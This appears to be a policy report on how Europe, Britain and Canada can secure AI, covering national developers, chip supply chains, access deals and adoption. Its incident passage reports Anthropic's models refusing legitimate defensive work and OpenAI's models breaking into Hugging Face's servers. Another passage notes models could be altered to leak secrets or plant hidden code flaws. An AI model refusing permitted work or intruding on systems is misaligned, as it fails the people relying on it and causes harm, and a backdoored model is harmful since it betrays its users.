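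Much of the money will go into buildings and chips. According to *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026), Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centres, including one running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wants to rely entirely on capacity that the company builds itself. Mistral plans to have up to one gigawatt across Europe by 2030, a hundred times the capacity of the 10-megawatt cluster on which it trained Large 4.

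Mistral finances this by selling the capacity before building it. Customers commit for about five years with no early exit, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Mistral can use the commitments to raise more money. The first five buyers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Microsoft has separately agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European capacity, which helps pay for the data centres but means an American company will use part of them.

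Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Mistral reports that the extra training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 per cent. The best Chinese open model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, scored 40 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. In blind comparisons of code, human graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64 per cent of cases, but to Claude Opus 5.5 in only 22 per cent. On Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, Large 4 scores 51 per cent, below open models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi at 57 and 56, which weakens Stock's claim that it is the best open model for cybersecurity.

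Mistral used a small cluster to train a model that roughly matches the best open models at coding. That is a considerable achievement, and stronger evidence for this view than any funding round.

### Britain's smaller bets

Britain has no independent company like Mistral or Cohere to back, since its strongest laboratory belongs to Google. The UK's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund therefore buys small stakes in many young companies. It offers them £1 million to £10 million of equity investment on market terms, fast visas for staff and up to a million hours of chip time on public supercomputers, according to its *Backing British AI Startups*. The fund's five priorities include computing infrastructure, such as chips, and new kinds of foundation model that need less compute than today's.

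A million chip-hours is equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year. If the chips were roughly comparable to H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or a seventieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. That is plenty for testing a new idea but far too little to compete with Mistral using existing methods. If one of the start-ups succeeded, it would soon need more money than the fund can provide, and American investors would probably be among those offering it.

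Britain is also training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. If the developers had the whole machine for three months, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat less than Mistral probably used for the first training of Large 4. But they have to share it with other projects. A model of that size could not replace the best American models, but it could be useful to public services, and training it would give British engineers experience that few people outside the big companies have.

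### Adapting someone else's open model

A country could also skip the initial training. Its companies and agencies could download the best open-weight model available, train it further on their own data and run it on their own machines. This avoids the most expensive step, which took 3,800 chips about two months for Large 4. The further training usually needs a small fraction of that. They could also switch to a better model whenever one came out.

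The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) makes this case for Britain, Japan and European countries. Its lead author, Guy Ward-Jackson, calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments", because any such model would fall behind the leaders within months. He would spend the money on shared software, datasets and tests, and use public procurement to support open standards. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, who wrote the foreword, credits open software with keeping his country's digital services running during the war.

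The country would still depend on somebody abroad to release the next model. For the strongest open models, that mostly means Chinese companies, since Mistral says its Large 4 significantly outperforms every open model from the United States. Stock warns that Beijing could restrict exports of future models. If it did, existing copies would keep working but slowly become outdated. Depending on one family of models also creates habits and software that are hard to change, which is why the Tony Blair Institute wants middle powers to help set the standards.

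Users also get any biases or hidden behaviour that the developer put into the model. According to Goldman, users outside China complain that Chinese models favour the Chinese government's views on history and politics. Stock adds that a developer could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. A model on a closed network cannot send them out, but one that writes code could still leave a hidden weakness in that code, and nobody can yet reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the model's parameters. Mistral's models avoid the suspicion of Chinese influence, but customers still have to trust Mistral.

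A good free model from China makes it harder to justify paying for a national one. The best argument for paying anyway is that the ability to train models is itself worth keeping. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst calls building a large language model from scratch "a wildly complicated engineering problem" in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026). If a country let its teams break up and the free releases then stopped, it could not quickly rebuild them. Keeping the teams is therefore a form of insurance, and its value depends on how likely the releases are to stop.

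### Whether customers will keep choosing these models

The growth figures show that a market for sovereign AI exists, but some of the demand comes from the companies' own investors. ASML has invested in Mistral and is one of the first buyers of its future capacity. Stanciuc notes that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of open-market demand than one from an outsider. Similarly, Bell is a Cohere customer and has invested in the company through its venture arm. Bergqvist's best counter-evidence is that Mistral is growing particularly in Asia and North America, where customers have no patriotic reason to buy French.

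Cost is a problem for Large 4. According to Nolan, when Artificial Analysis tested the preview, each task cost over four times as much as on a comparably capable open model. Mistral says the released version uses 47 per cent fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than GLM-5.3 on coding tasks. That should reduce the cost per task, though the cost also depends on the price of each token.

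An incident in July 2026 supports both sides. After OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The staff switched to an open model, as Mistral would have advised, but they chose one from Z.ai; Mistral's Large 4 did not exist yet. Mistral has since made this kind of work a selling point, and its model will reproduce security flaws that leading closed models refuse to reproduce.

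Whether customers stay with a national AI company probably depends on how much its models' lag in capability matters for their task. An insurer whose model reads claims accurately enough can choose on price, privacy and continuity, but a bank's defences have to keep up with the attackers' models. A national model is therefore a reasonable choice for the insurer and a risky one for the bank, except for defensive work that the stronger models refuse to do. A government that required every agency to buy from national companies would ignore this difference. Carney's office says instead that the Cohere investment will give businesses and governments "more choice".

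### What a stake secures, and the American share in it

A holding of about 4.5 per cent would not normally let Canada decide anything at Cohere. The published conditions cover jobs, investment and the location of the company's headquarters. They do not give the government a veto over a sale, priority in a shortage, or a copy of the models to keep if the company fails. A company with a local headquarters can still be foreign-owned, as DeepMind is. Paying in stages gives Ottawa some leverage until it pays the last instalment.

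Canada has a stronger tool in the Investment Canada Act, which let the government block a foreign takeover on national security grounds even before it bought any shares. Carney defends the purchase mainly as a commercial investment that will help Cohere grow and give Canadians a share of the gains, and it may turn out well on those terms. If Canada wanted security of supply, a contract that placed Cohere's models on government servers, with the right to keep running and modifying them, would provide more of it than the shares do.

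Public ownership also has political drawbacks. KIberblick points out that public money in Mistral supports the company's claim to be sovereign but also makes it politically dependent. A government that owns part of an AI company, buys from it and regulates it will find it awkward to tell an agency that a competitor's product is better.

Mistral's American investors matter less than they might seem to. Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Nvidia own minority stakes, which do not let them switch off a model running in a French hospital. They could still press for a sale or a stock-market listing, and Bergqvist says a listing remains an option.

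Dependence on American chips is a more serious weakness. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia's hardware, and its planned gigawatt of data centres will probably use much more of it. If the US government stopped the sales, the chips already in Europe would keep working for years, and customers could keep using their existing models. But Mistral could not build the clusters it needs for later models, and it would fall further behind. Owning the data centres protects it from an American cloud provider's decisions but not from an export ban on chips. The end-to-end control Gomez describes is therefore out of reach for now. Cohere and Mistral can offer customers continued use of today's models during a dispute, and customers say losing that access is the risk they worry about most.

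## The case for buying access and bargaining with supply-chain strengths

A third group would leave frontier models to the Americans and focus on buying access to them on secure terms. They see companies like Mistral and Cohere as a useful reserve but expect them to stay behind. They think a buyer gets secure terms only if it has something the seller needs, so they want the EU, the UK and Canada to hold on to the parts of the AI supply chain where they are hard to replace.

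### Leicht's argument for imports

Leicht makes the most detailed version of this case in *Import Imperatives*, where he warns against two mistakes. The first is to assume that AI will spread as earlier software did and that someone will always be willing to sell it. A government that assumes this may end up begging for access at the last minute, on the seller's terms. The second is to conclude that because frontier AI is so important, a country must build it at home. He argues that this wastes time and money on a part of the industry where margins are low and the winner takes nearly everything.

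Leicht's case for buying the best models, and not just good ones, rests on competition. High-frequency traders already pay heavily to save microseconds, and he expects AI to make many other markets nearly as unforgiving. He also expects governments to face a flood of AI-written regulatory filings and legal challenges, as well as attacks by criminals and hostile states using stolen or jailbroken models close to the frontier. He grants that all this is uncertain, but thinks the odds are high enough that a responsible government should keep access to the best models. The trading example is extreme, since few industries reward being first so heavily, but the point about attackers is hard to dismiss after Mythos.

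Leicht then argues that middle powers are very unlikely to build such models themselves, because they have less capital, energy and talent and fewer chips. Even their most ambitious planned projects would only match the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier. Neither he nor *Europe 2031* expects a cheaper research path to overcome this. The exception is his own proposal for a $500 billion allied laboratory, which he doubts anyone will pay for.

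Leicht worries about national companies because they fail slowly. A minister who has put a few hundred million into one can respond to every warning by saying that the project is going well, until it is too late to try anything else. The government may also push its own offices to use the weaker product. Leicht cites the French civil service, where he complains that meetings begin with a five-minute struggle to log in to a home-grown substitute for Zoom. He would give such companies limited support, but not at the expense of imports.

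That leaves importing, but he thinks middle powers do it badly. They download open models, pay a developer for each use or take out subscriptions. The open models are usually a generation behind. The developers are young companies that keep changing their prices and products, and customers can rarely enforce the terms they buy on.

Leicht proposes a different remedy for each of three dangers. First, a supplier might raise prices or offer a worse version, as any software vendor might. Leicht would keep the surrounding software independent of any one model, so that the customer can switch. Second, when chips are scarce, a supplier might ration access and use the chips for training or for American customers. No country can stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil, so Leicht would spread purchases across data centres in several countries, including some at home. Third, a supplier might cut a country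 off. He calls this a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility, though the June order makes it look less remote. To protect against it, he proposes a few high-security data centres for national-security work, plus a developer such as Mistral as a shared reserve for European allies.

### Specialising, aligning and the limits of self-reliance

Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, describes two strategies that fit this view. The first is specialisation, in which a country makes itself indispensable in one or two parts of the supply chain and trades that position for long-term access to models or compute. The second is alignment, in which a country commits itself to one superpower in return for privileged treatment. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The UAE offered capital,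 energy and a useful location, and obtained large data centres and access to advanced models. Canada, with its land and hydropower, could offer something similar more easily than most European countries.

Both strategies can go wrong. A country that aligns with a patron can do little if the patron's priorities change, and it may lose access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. A country that specialises has to guess which component will matter in the 2030s, and then keep the company that makes it. Chatham House considers Google's purchase of DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain, and wants governments to have the power to block such sales.

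In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Siyi Liu of the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge argues that total self-reliance is an illusion because the AI supply chain includes energy, raw materials, chips, cloud services, data and skilled people. She proposes that small groups of countries combine their specialities. For the light-based components of advanced AI chips, for instance, the French company Soitec works on the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor on the wafers, and Lumentum in the United States and Sivers in Sweden on the lasers.

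Liu also notes that Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea developed its own suppliers in response. She offers this as a warning against using trade as a weapon. The episode also suggests that a country can become self-reliant in a single product, and that a country that uses a chokepoint may soon lose it.

### What an access agreement could contain

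Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the big developers. These would cover the government's own use and set conditions for the contracts that private firms sign. OpenAI already makes deals with countries, but he finds most of them too limited to supply a whole economy. An agreement with Washington would carry more authority, but the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, which he thinks pointed in the right direction, has stalled. He also favours company deals because a developer that depends on data centres in Britain or Germany would lobby hard against cutting those countries off.

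Guaranteed capacity would probably be the most valuable term in an agreement, because a general promise of access means little when chips run short. The agreement could reserve a fixed amount of compute and require the developer to spread any shortage evenly between American and foreign customers. This would be difficult to enforce. Leicht points out that oil exporters can always blame problems outside the contract, and AI companies could do the same.

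Local hosting makes such a promise easier to check, since the chips are in the customer's country and subject to its courts. For the most sensitive work, a developer could install its model in a government data centre with no outside connection. The developer would probably agree to this only for a few well-guarded sites, because it would be handing over its most valuable asset. Local hosting also would not avoid an order like the one in June, which applied to users by nationality.

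If a developer gave a year's notice before withdrawing a model, a hospital could use that time to test a replacement. But a company can't promise notice of a decision that its own government makes. Chatham House recommends covering those decisions with agreements between governments that state when either side may suspend supply. A stronger agreement would let customers keep running installed models for a fixed period after a suspension.

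With early testing, a government's experts could look for dangers in a model and repair the country's own systems before the model is released. Britain had this early access to Mythos in April, and providing it requires little of a developer.

American companies have some reason to accept such terms, because they want foreign revenue and sites for data centres. Leicht adds that if their offers are bad, middle powers may turn to sovereignty projects that cost the Americans sales. To get more than the standard terms, middle powers would need more bargaining power than this gives them.

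### ASML and the machines that print AI chips

Europe's strongest asset is ASML, which makes machines that print the patterns on chips. Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, they coat the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch along the pattern. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's older machines use deep-ultraviolet light, at 193 nanometres for the most advanced of them, and its best ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces the EUV light by turning about 50,000 droplets of molten tin into glowing plasma every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine directs it with mirrors in a vacuum. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, uses EUV to print their finest layers.

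ASML needed about two decades and more than €6 billion to make extreme ultraviolet lithography work, and its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon gave up. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for it. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and €4.7 billion of research spending in one year. A competitor would have to find its own sources for the parts that are hardest to make, then persuade a chipmaker to trust an unproven machine in a factory that costs tens of billions. Even with American money, that would probably take most of a decade.

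The United States also has leverage over ASML. Much of the early EUV research came from American national laboratories, and ASML gained access to it by joining a consortium that Intel had started. Patents last twenty years, so the oldest ones from that research have expired. But the light source still comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over some foreign products that rely on American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that these include ASML's machines.

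The Dutch government could refuse export licences for ASML machines bound for Taiwan or the United States. Chipmakers would have to postpone new factories, but their existing machines would keep running, so the pressure would build slowly. Stopping maintenance would hurt sooner. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect advanced Chinese factories to lose the use of their tools within a year without foreign servicing, though in its view local engineers and unofficial parts would keep many of them going. With either step, ASML would lose its best customers. European AI companies would also suffer, because Mistral's Nvidia chips come from the same Taiwanese factories.

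The US government could retaliate by stopping Cymer's deliveries, but that would also halt production of machines that American chipmakers need. It would be more likely to impose tariffs or withhold military help. ASML therefore gives the Dutch government a credible response to something as drastic as a complete cut-off from American AI. It is much less useful against a price rise or a six-month delay, because nobody would believe that the Dutch would stop the world's chip industry over either.

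So far, the United States has influenced ASML's sales more than the Netherlands has used those sales to influence the United States. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join American controls on chip-making tools for China, as CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* recounts. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further by giving allies 150 days to match American rules on selling and servicing these machines. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to the allies' companies, which could face fines and lose access to American technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in December to argue against the bill. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue,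 and a Democratic senator thinks the bill may slip to next year because it needs amending.

European governments have won such a dispute before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts the comparison holds, because Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also tacitly accepted some American control over chip tools. Access to frontier AI might unite Europeans as the pipeline did, if enough of them saw it as equally vital.

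### Zeiss, imec and Arm

The mirrors in an EUV machine come from Carl Zeiss SMT in southern Germany. They are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. ASML has no other optics supplier and warns in its annual report, as quoted by the blog longform.social, that without enough optics it would be "materially unable to conduct its business". A German foundation owns the Zeiss group, and ASML owns nearly a quarter of the optics company. Replacing Zeiss could take as long as replacing ASML. But since the mirrors go to ASML, Germany could use them against Washington only by cutting off the supply of ASML's machines. Zeiss therefore gives Berlin a say over the existing chokepoint but doesn't create a second one, and the cost and likely American response would be much the same as if the Dutch withheld the machines.

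Imec, a non-profit research centre in Leuven, tests manufacturing methods that chipmakers will need years later. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all work with it because sharing the research is cheaper than each doing it separately. The Flemish government helps to fund imec and has some influence over it. Excluding American companies would slow their research but not their current production, and they could move the work to centres such as the one in Albany, New York. Imec would lose income and, worse, its reputation for neutrality.

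Arm, in Cambridge, designs the basic instructions and processor cores used in nearly all smartphones and a growing number of data-centre chips, including the Grace processors in Mistral's cluster. Britain has little control over it. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and still owns most of it, and the shares trade in New York. Arm's customers hold long licences and could switch to Intel's or AMD's processors or the free RISC-V standard. Rewriting their software would take years in some cases, but a British attempt to block new licences would probably encourage customers to adopt RISC-V and Arm's engineers to move to California. It could also prompt Washington to restrict the American design software that Arm uses.

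### Customers, data and testing expertise

The EU can also threaten to close its market of about 450 million people. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, allows it to restrict services, investment and public contracts if another country tries to coerce it, provided a qualified majority of member states agrees. In normal times, American companies could not quickly replace European customers, but when chips are scarce they can sell the same computing capacity to others, so losing a customer hurts them less. A ban would also leave European firms with weaker models, which Leicht wants to avoid. Smaller measures, such as making public contracts conditional on good access terms, would do less harm and be more credible. Washington would probably respond with tariffs.

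European industry also has data that is not available on the internet, including records of how machines wear out, how chemical plants run and how patients respond to drugs. Thousands of companies and hospitals own this data, so no government can offer or withhold all of it. American developers could collect similar data from factories at home, but records that cover decades would be hard to reproduce. The main risk for owners is selling a copy, because a developer that has trained a model on it needs nothing more from them. Owners would do better to keep the data on their own servers and let developers use it there in exchange for the resulting model. Washington could do little about such contracts except restrict the models.

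Leicht values the factories even more than the data. If a model designs a new drug, somebody still has to run trials and build a production plant, and Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this. He expects these assets to become more valuable as intelligence becomes cheap, and wants governments to stop foreign buyers from acquiring them before their owners notice the change in value. The United States would still have a reason to build its own factories, so if Europe doesn't modernise its plants, its advantage would last a few years at most.

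The state-run AI Security Institute gives Britain another kind of influence. Developers let it test unreleased models because its staff find problems the developers have missed. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Another country would need a few years to build an equal team, but the American government and private testers could take over much of the work sooner. Britain does better to offer its expertise in return for early access to new models. Threatening to stop testing would be pointless, since Britain would only lose that access. Washington could still end the exchange with an order like June's.

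Few of these assets are shared between countries. Britain and Canada have no vote on Dutch export licences, and the Netherlands has no testing institute of comparable standing. This is the practical case for the joint negotiations that Leicht and Liu both favour. But the Dutch would bear most of the burden of a threat to restrict their exports, even if Canadians benefited from it, so they would want something substantial in return.

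### Public money for chips in Brussels and London

The EU set out in 2023 to double its share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030. According to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), the share was 8.6 per cent in 2021 and 8.8 per cent in 2025. At that pace, reaching the target would take more than two centuries. Audibert (2026), in *Chips act 2.0*, a briefing for the European Parliament, cites worldwide sales of $796 billion in 2025 and a projection of $1.91 trillion for 2027. Just to keep its share, the EU would have to raise its sales from about $70 billion to $168 billion in two years. Most of the growth comes from AI processors and their memory, of which Europe makes very little, so its share may well fall.

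In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, the Chips Act 2.0, which the Parliament's industry committee is considering. Audibert describes the old law as too focused on huge factories and too little on advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. The new one would keep three strands: research and production capacity, security of supply and demand, and preparation for crises. It would also strengthen fields in which Europe already leads, including lithography. That would help Europe bargain more than meeting the 20 per cent target would. ASML has power over AI companies even though it makes no chips, whereas a fifth of the market in ordinary car chips would give Europe sales but little of that power.

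Money remains a problem. In November the EU announced €525 million for chip-design companies (Euronews, *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers*, 2026), about a ninth of what ASML spends on research every year.

Britain has chosen to be an early customer for new AI chips. Its £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, and the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £150 million of that for novel chips that start-ups have yet to bring to market. This commitment helps start-ups raise money and book manufacturers. In December ministers awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. All three are trying to make AI chips that use less energy, and Lumai is doing so by computing with light.

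Fractile, based in London and Bristol, is the most prominent of the three. In November it raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The investors included Alphabet's CapitalG and the state's Sovereign AI fund, which owns at most 0.2 per cent of the company if it kept to its usual limit of £10 million. Ministers can block a takeover on national security grounds, and the purchase contracts give Fractile a reason to stay.

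Even if its chips work well, Fractile will not soon be as hard to replace as ASML. Customers can choose among Nvidia, Google and several American start-ups, and Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips, so Fractile will probably depend on a foreign manufacturer. Britain could still gain jobs, tax revenue and cheaper inference. To gain bargaining power, it would need to supply a component that Nvidia or Google could not buy elsewhere, and none of the three companies is known to have one yet.

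## The case for putting adoption ahead of frontier development

Supporters of the first three views mostly argue about how to get good AI models. People who would put adoption first think it is harder to put those models to use, because hospitals, factories and offices have to change how they work before a model helps them much. They expect most of the gains to go to economies that manage this well, whoever built the models.

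### Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest historical argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country gets ahead more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by dominating the new industries of its time, though the latter is a common explanation in economic history. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, can improve nearly every industry, but they take decades to pay off. Many factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. Productivity rose strongly only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work.

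Ding compares three periods. In the first industrial revolution, France had the better elite scientific schools, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery in ordinary workshops. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany dominated synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits American machine tools, which spread from one industry to the next, and colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that American firms of all kinds took up computers faster, helped by universities that had expanded computer science early. He concludes that a broad base of competent engineers matters more than a few brilliant ones.

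The historical cases support an adoption-first strategy for middle powers less than they seem to, because British workshops built much of Britain's machinery and American companies made the machine tools and the computers. The cases show that dominating one new industry is not enough, but not that a country can import the central technology and still come out ahead.

### Advice for middle powers

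Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern make a similar argument for Britain and Canada in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. They think models "near the front of the pack" are good enough for most work in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, but not for some military uses in which milliseconds count. They say both countries have strong research but struggle to turn it into working systems, and each is too small to do so cheaply alone.

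They propose a UK-Canada partnership with five pillars:

- **Defence accelerator:** a joint fund would pay for military AI that is close to use, including hardware that venture investors avoid.
- **Procurement and standards:** the two governments would buy AI together and align their certification, which would give suppliers a larger market.
- **Testing:** Canada would work with Britain's AI Security Institute instead of duplicating its expertise.
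- **Military trials:** the armed forces would try out systems in shared exercises and war games.
- **Talent:** Canada would adopt Britain's higher pay for technical civil servants, and a new visa scheme would let specialists work in either country.

Most of this would help ministries and armies. Common standards would also reach private firms, but the two economies together are less than a third the size of the EU's. Partly for that reason, the commentary proposes adding European and Asian allies later. Little in the plan would train the ordinary engineers and technicians who matter most on Ding's account.

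*The Race Worth Winning* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes fitting frontier AI into a country's government and economy as the work of a generation, and the one race that middle powers can still win. They have functioning industries and bureaucracies to transform. The paper warns them against half measures and waiting for a home-grown model that never comes. But it leaves open how they could guarantee access to imported models, and how they would support their citizens if the income from AI went abroad.

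### The EU envoy's blueprint

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, became the EU's special envoy for industrial AI in June 2026. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he told the 27 commissioners in private that using AI to raise Europe's slow productivity mattered more than racing to build the best models. Twelve days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in her annual address that Europe could get the most value from AI without building frontier models.

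Snabe delivered his strategy on 30 November, four months early, because AI was advancing fast. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that the strategy prioritises health, transport, agriculture and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Each sector has a goal for 2030 and steps to take within 12 months. Slides that Commission staff saw in August give some idea of the measures, such as easier testing of self-driving cars and a digital adviser for farmers.

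Snabe's blueprint covers AI development as well as adoption. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) lists ten initiatives, one for each sector and four for AI models, governance, compute and semiconductors. Under the blueprint, Europe would have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, its own chip-design house, and its own language and industrial models.

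It also recommends simpler rules, more data sharing, targeted finance and certification of AI models. Certification could speed up adoption considerably. If one assessment were valid throughout the EU, a small hospital could buy a diagnostic model without repeating the tests that a large one had already done. But developers replace their models every few months, so a certificate would soon be out of date unless it also covered updates.

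Trade unionists worry that simpler AI rules could make workplaces less safe. The EU had already loosened some rules in May 2026, when it removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. The Commission has until August 2028 to write replacement safeguards into the rules for machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. Clear duties might also help adoption, since a warehouse owner who doesn't know who is liable for such an accident has good reason not to replace an older forklift with one that uses AI.

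According to the blueprint, as quoted in B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), Europe has about 12 to 18 months to create momentum if it wants to be among the leaders in industrial AI. That window would close between November 2027 and May 2028, before the deadline for the machinery safeguards. The plan is not binding, and it is open for public comment until 22 January 2027, nearly two months into the window. Such a short window is also hard to reconcile with Ding's history, in which countries pulled ahead over decades. It makes more sense for robotics, where early suppliers could set the standards, than for a hospital choosing software.

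Snabe's position at Siemens has drawn criticism too. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reports that Siemens had helped to roll back the AI Act only weeks before his appointment. The Commission checked for conflicts and found none. *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026) says the post is unpaid and that he will suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai. However, Siemens sells factory automation, so it stands to gain from two of his six sectors. This is a reason to check the advice against other evidence, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

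### How many firms use AI

The European Commission reports that the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20.0 per cent in 2025, with more than half of the increase in the final year. Britain's Office for National Statistics, Statistics Canada and the US Census Bureau run their own surveys, each with a different question.

| Region | Date | Firms using AI | Firms covered | What counts as use |
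|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2025 | 20.0% | 10 or more workers | Any of a list of AI technologies |
| UK | September 2025 | 23% | Includes smaller firms | Any form of AI, at present |
| Canada | Second quarter of 2025 | 12.2% | Includes smaller firms | Producing goods or delivering services, past 12 months |
| United States, old question | Autumn 2025 | About 10% | Includes smaller firms | Producing goods or services, past two weeks |
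| United States, new question | End of 2025 | About 17–18% | Includes smaller firms | Any business function, past two weeks |

The two American rows show how much the wording matters. When the Census Bureau began asking about all business functions, such as marketing and accounts, the share rose by more than two-thirds within weeks. Canada's question resembles the old American one, so its 12.2 per cent probably understates use compared with Britain's 23 per cent. The EU figure leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, which use AI less, so it is higher than it would be on the British or American basis. All these figures are about a year old, and current use is almost certainly higher.

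The European Investment Bank asked firms in the EU and the United States the same questions in its 2025 survey. About 37 per cent of EU firms and 36 per cent of American firms used generative AI, but the American firms were more likely to use it in several parts of the business. Europe's problem therefore seems to be limited use within firms more than reluctance to try AI. The share of firms using AI doesn't show this, because a company that uses a chatbot to polish its emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production line.

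### What use adds to productivity

Forecasts of the overall gain vary widely. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI could profitably take over 4.6 per cent of work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) put estimates from other studies into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Both papers relied on experiments with models from before 2024. AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent looks much too low.

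There is also some direct evidence from firms, and it fits Ding's theory well. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, studied more than 12,000 European firms. They found that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4 per cent, with no loss of jobs in the short run. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit, and the gains were larger where firms spent more on training and software.

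A gain of that size across half of the EU's economy would be worth about $420 billion a year, more than 400 times the revenue Mistral hopes to reach by the end of 2026. But this comparison overstates the case for adoption, because firms will adopt a good deal of AI whatever governments do. A fair test would count only the adoption the policy causes, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Europe's experience with computers is partly evidence against putting adoption first. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that, outside the technology sector, EU productivity had grown about as fast as America's over the previous twenty years. So Europe fell behind largely because it had few big technology companies, and adoption alone would not have solved that problem. The Commission attributes the remaining gap of almost 20 per cent in labour productivity to weaknesses in both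 producing and adopting technology.

But Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) that American-owned companies in Europe got more out of computers than other companies there, and attributed this to better management of people. All the companies could buy the same machines, so the difference lay in how they used them. Draghi's finding is a good reason to want some technology companies, but a weaker reason to want a frontier laboratory in particular, since the sector also includes software firms that build on other people's models.

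### Who keeps the profits

*The Race Worth Winning* warns that AI could move income from workers to owners of capital, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. Suppose a German firm stops paying a clerk €60,000 a year and pays an American company €10,000 for AI that does the same work. The firm's profit rises by €50,000. If the clerk finds no other job, Germany's national income still falls by €10,000, the amount now paid to the American company. If the clerk finds an equally productive job, national income rises by €50,000. Most of the gain from adoption therefore depends on people moving to other useful work.

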